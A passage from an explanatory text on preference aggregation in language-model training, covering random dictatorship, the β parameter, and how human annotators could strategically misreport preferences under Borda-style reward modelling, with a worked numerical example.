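No algorithm can implement random dictatorship from anonymous comparisons, because different shares of favourites can produce the same p*. Kim and colleagues therefore use the limits that p* places on those shares and aim for a weaker guarantee. A developer who can collect new data can more simply show people the whole list of responses and ask which they like best. With two responses and a neutral starting model, standard training with β = 1 is already proportional. But developers mainly use β to keep the model's language coherent, and a value chosen for that purpose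 will rarely be 1.

### Strategic answers

The analysis so far assumes that annotators answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count, a well-known result in voting theory, and that training on comparisons therefore gives annotators a reason to misreport.

In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. With honest answers, B gets the highest reward because its average win rate is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. The larger group cannot raise A's average, since its members already choose A every time, but they can lower B's by falsely choosing C over B. If they all do this, B's average falls to 0.4 and A wins, though just over a third of the group would be enough.

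The smaller group can retaliate by pretending that C is its favourite. Its members like A least, so they would rather C won once B has no chance. C then wins every comparison with B and 40% of those with A, for an average of 0.7, while A averages 0.6. The reward model therefore ranks C first, although every annotator actually prefers B to C.

This kind of lie can help an annotator only when there are at least three responses. With two, an annotator who wants y₁ to win can do no better than choose it. Average utility is easier to manipulate if developers measure it by asking for ratings, because the 30% who lose 3 could report a loss of 300. Under max-min, a group gains by appearing worse off than it is. Random dictatorship gives annotators no reason to lie, since an annotator's answer matters only when it decides the outcome. Kim and colleagues' method gives weaker protection by limiting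 how far a group can raise its favourite's probability above the group's share of the population.

Ordinary contractors seem less likely to use such tactics. Each sees a small fraction of the pairs, knows little about how others answer, and may never use the resulting model. An organised group of users who rate a public chatbot would be better placed to use them, particularly if a few active people supply most of the feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues inferred the incentive from voting theory but did not test whether annotators act on it.
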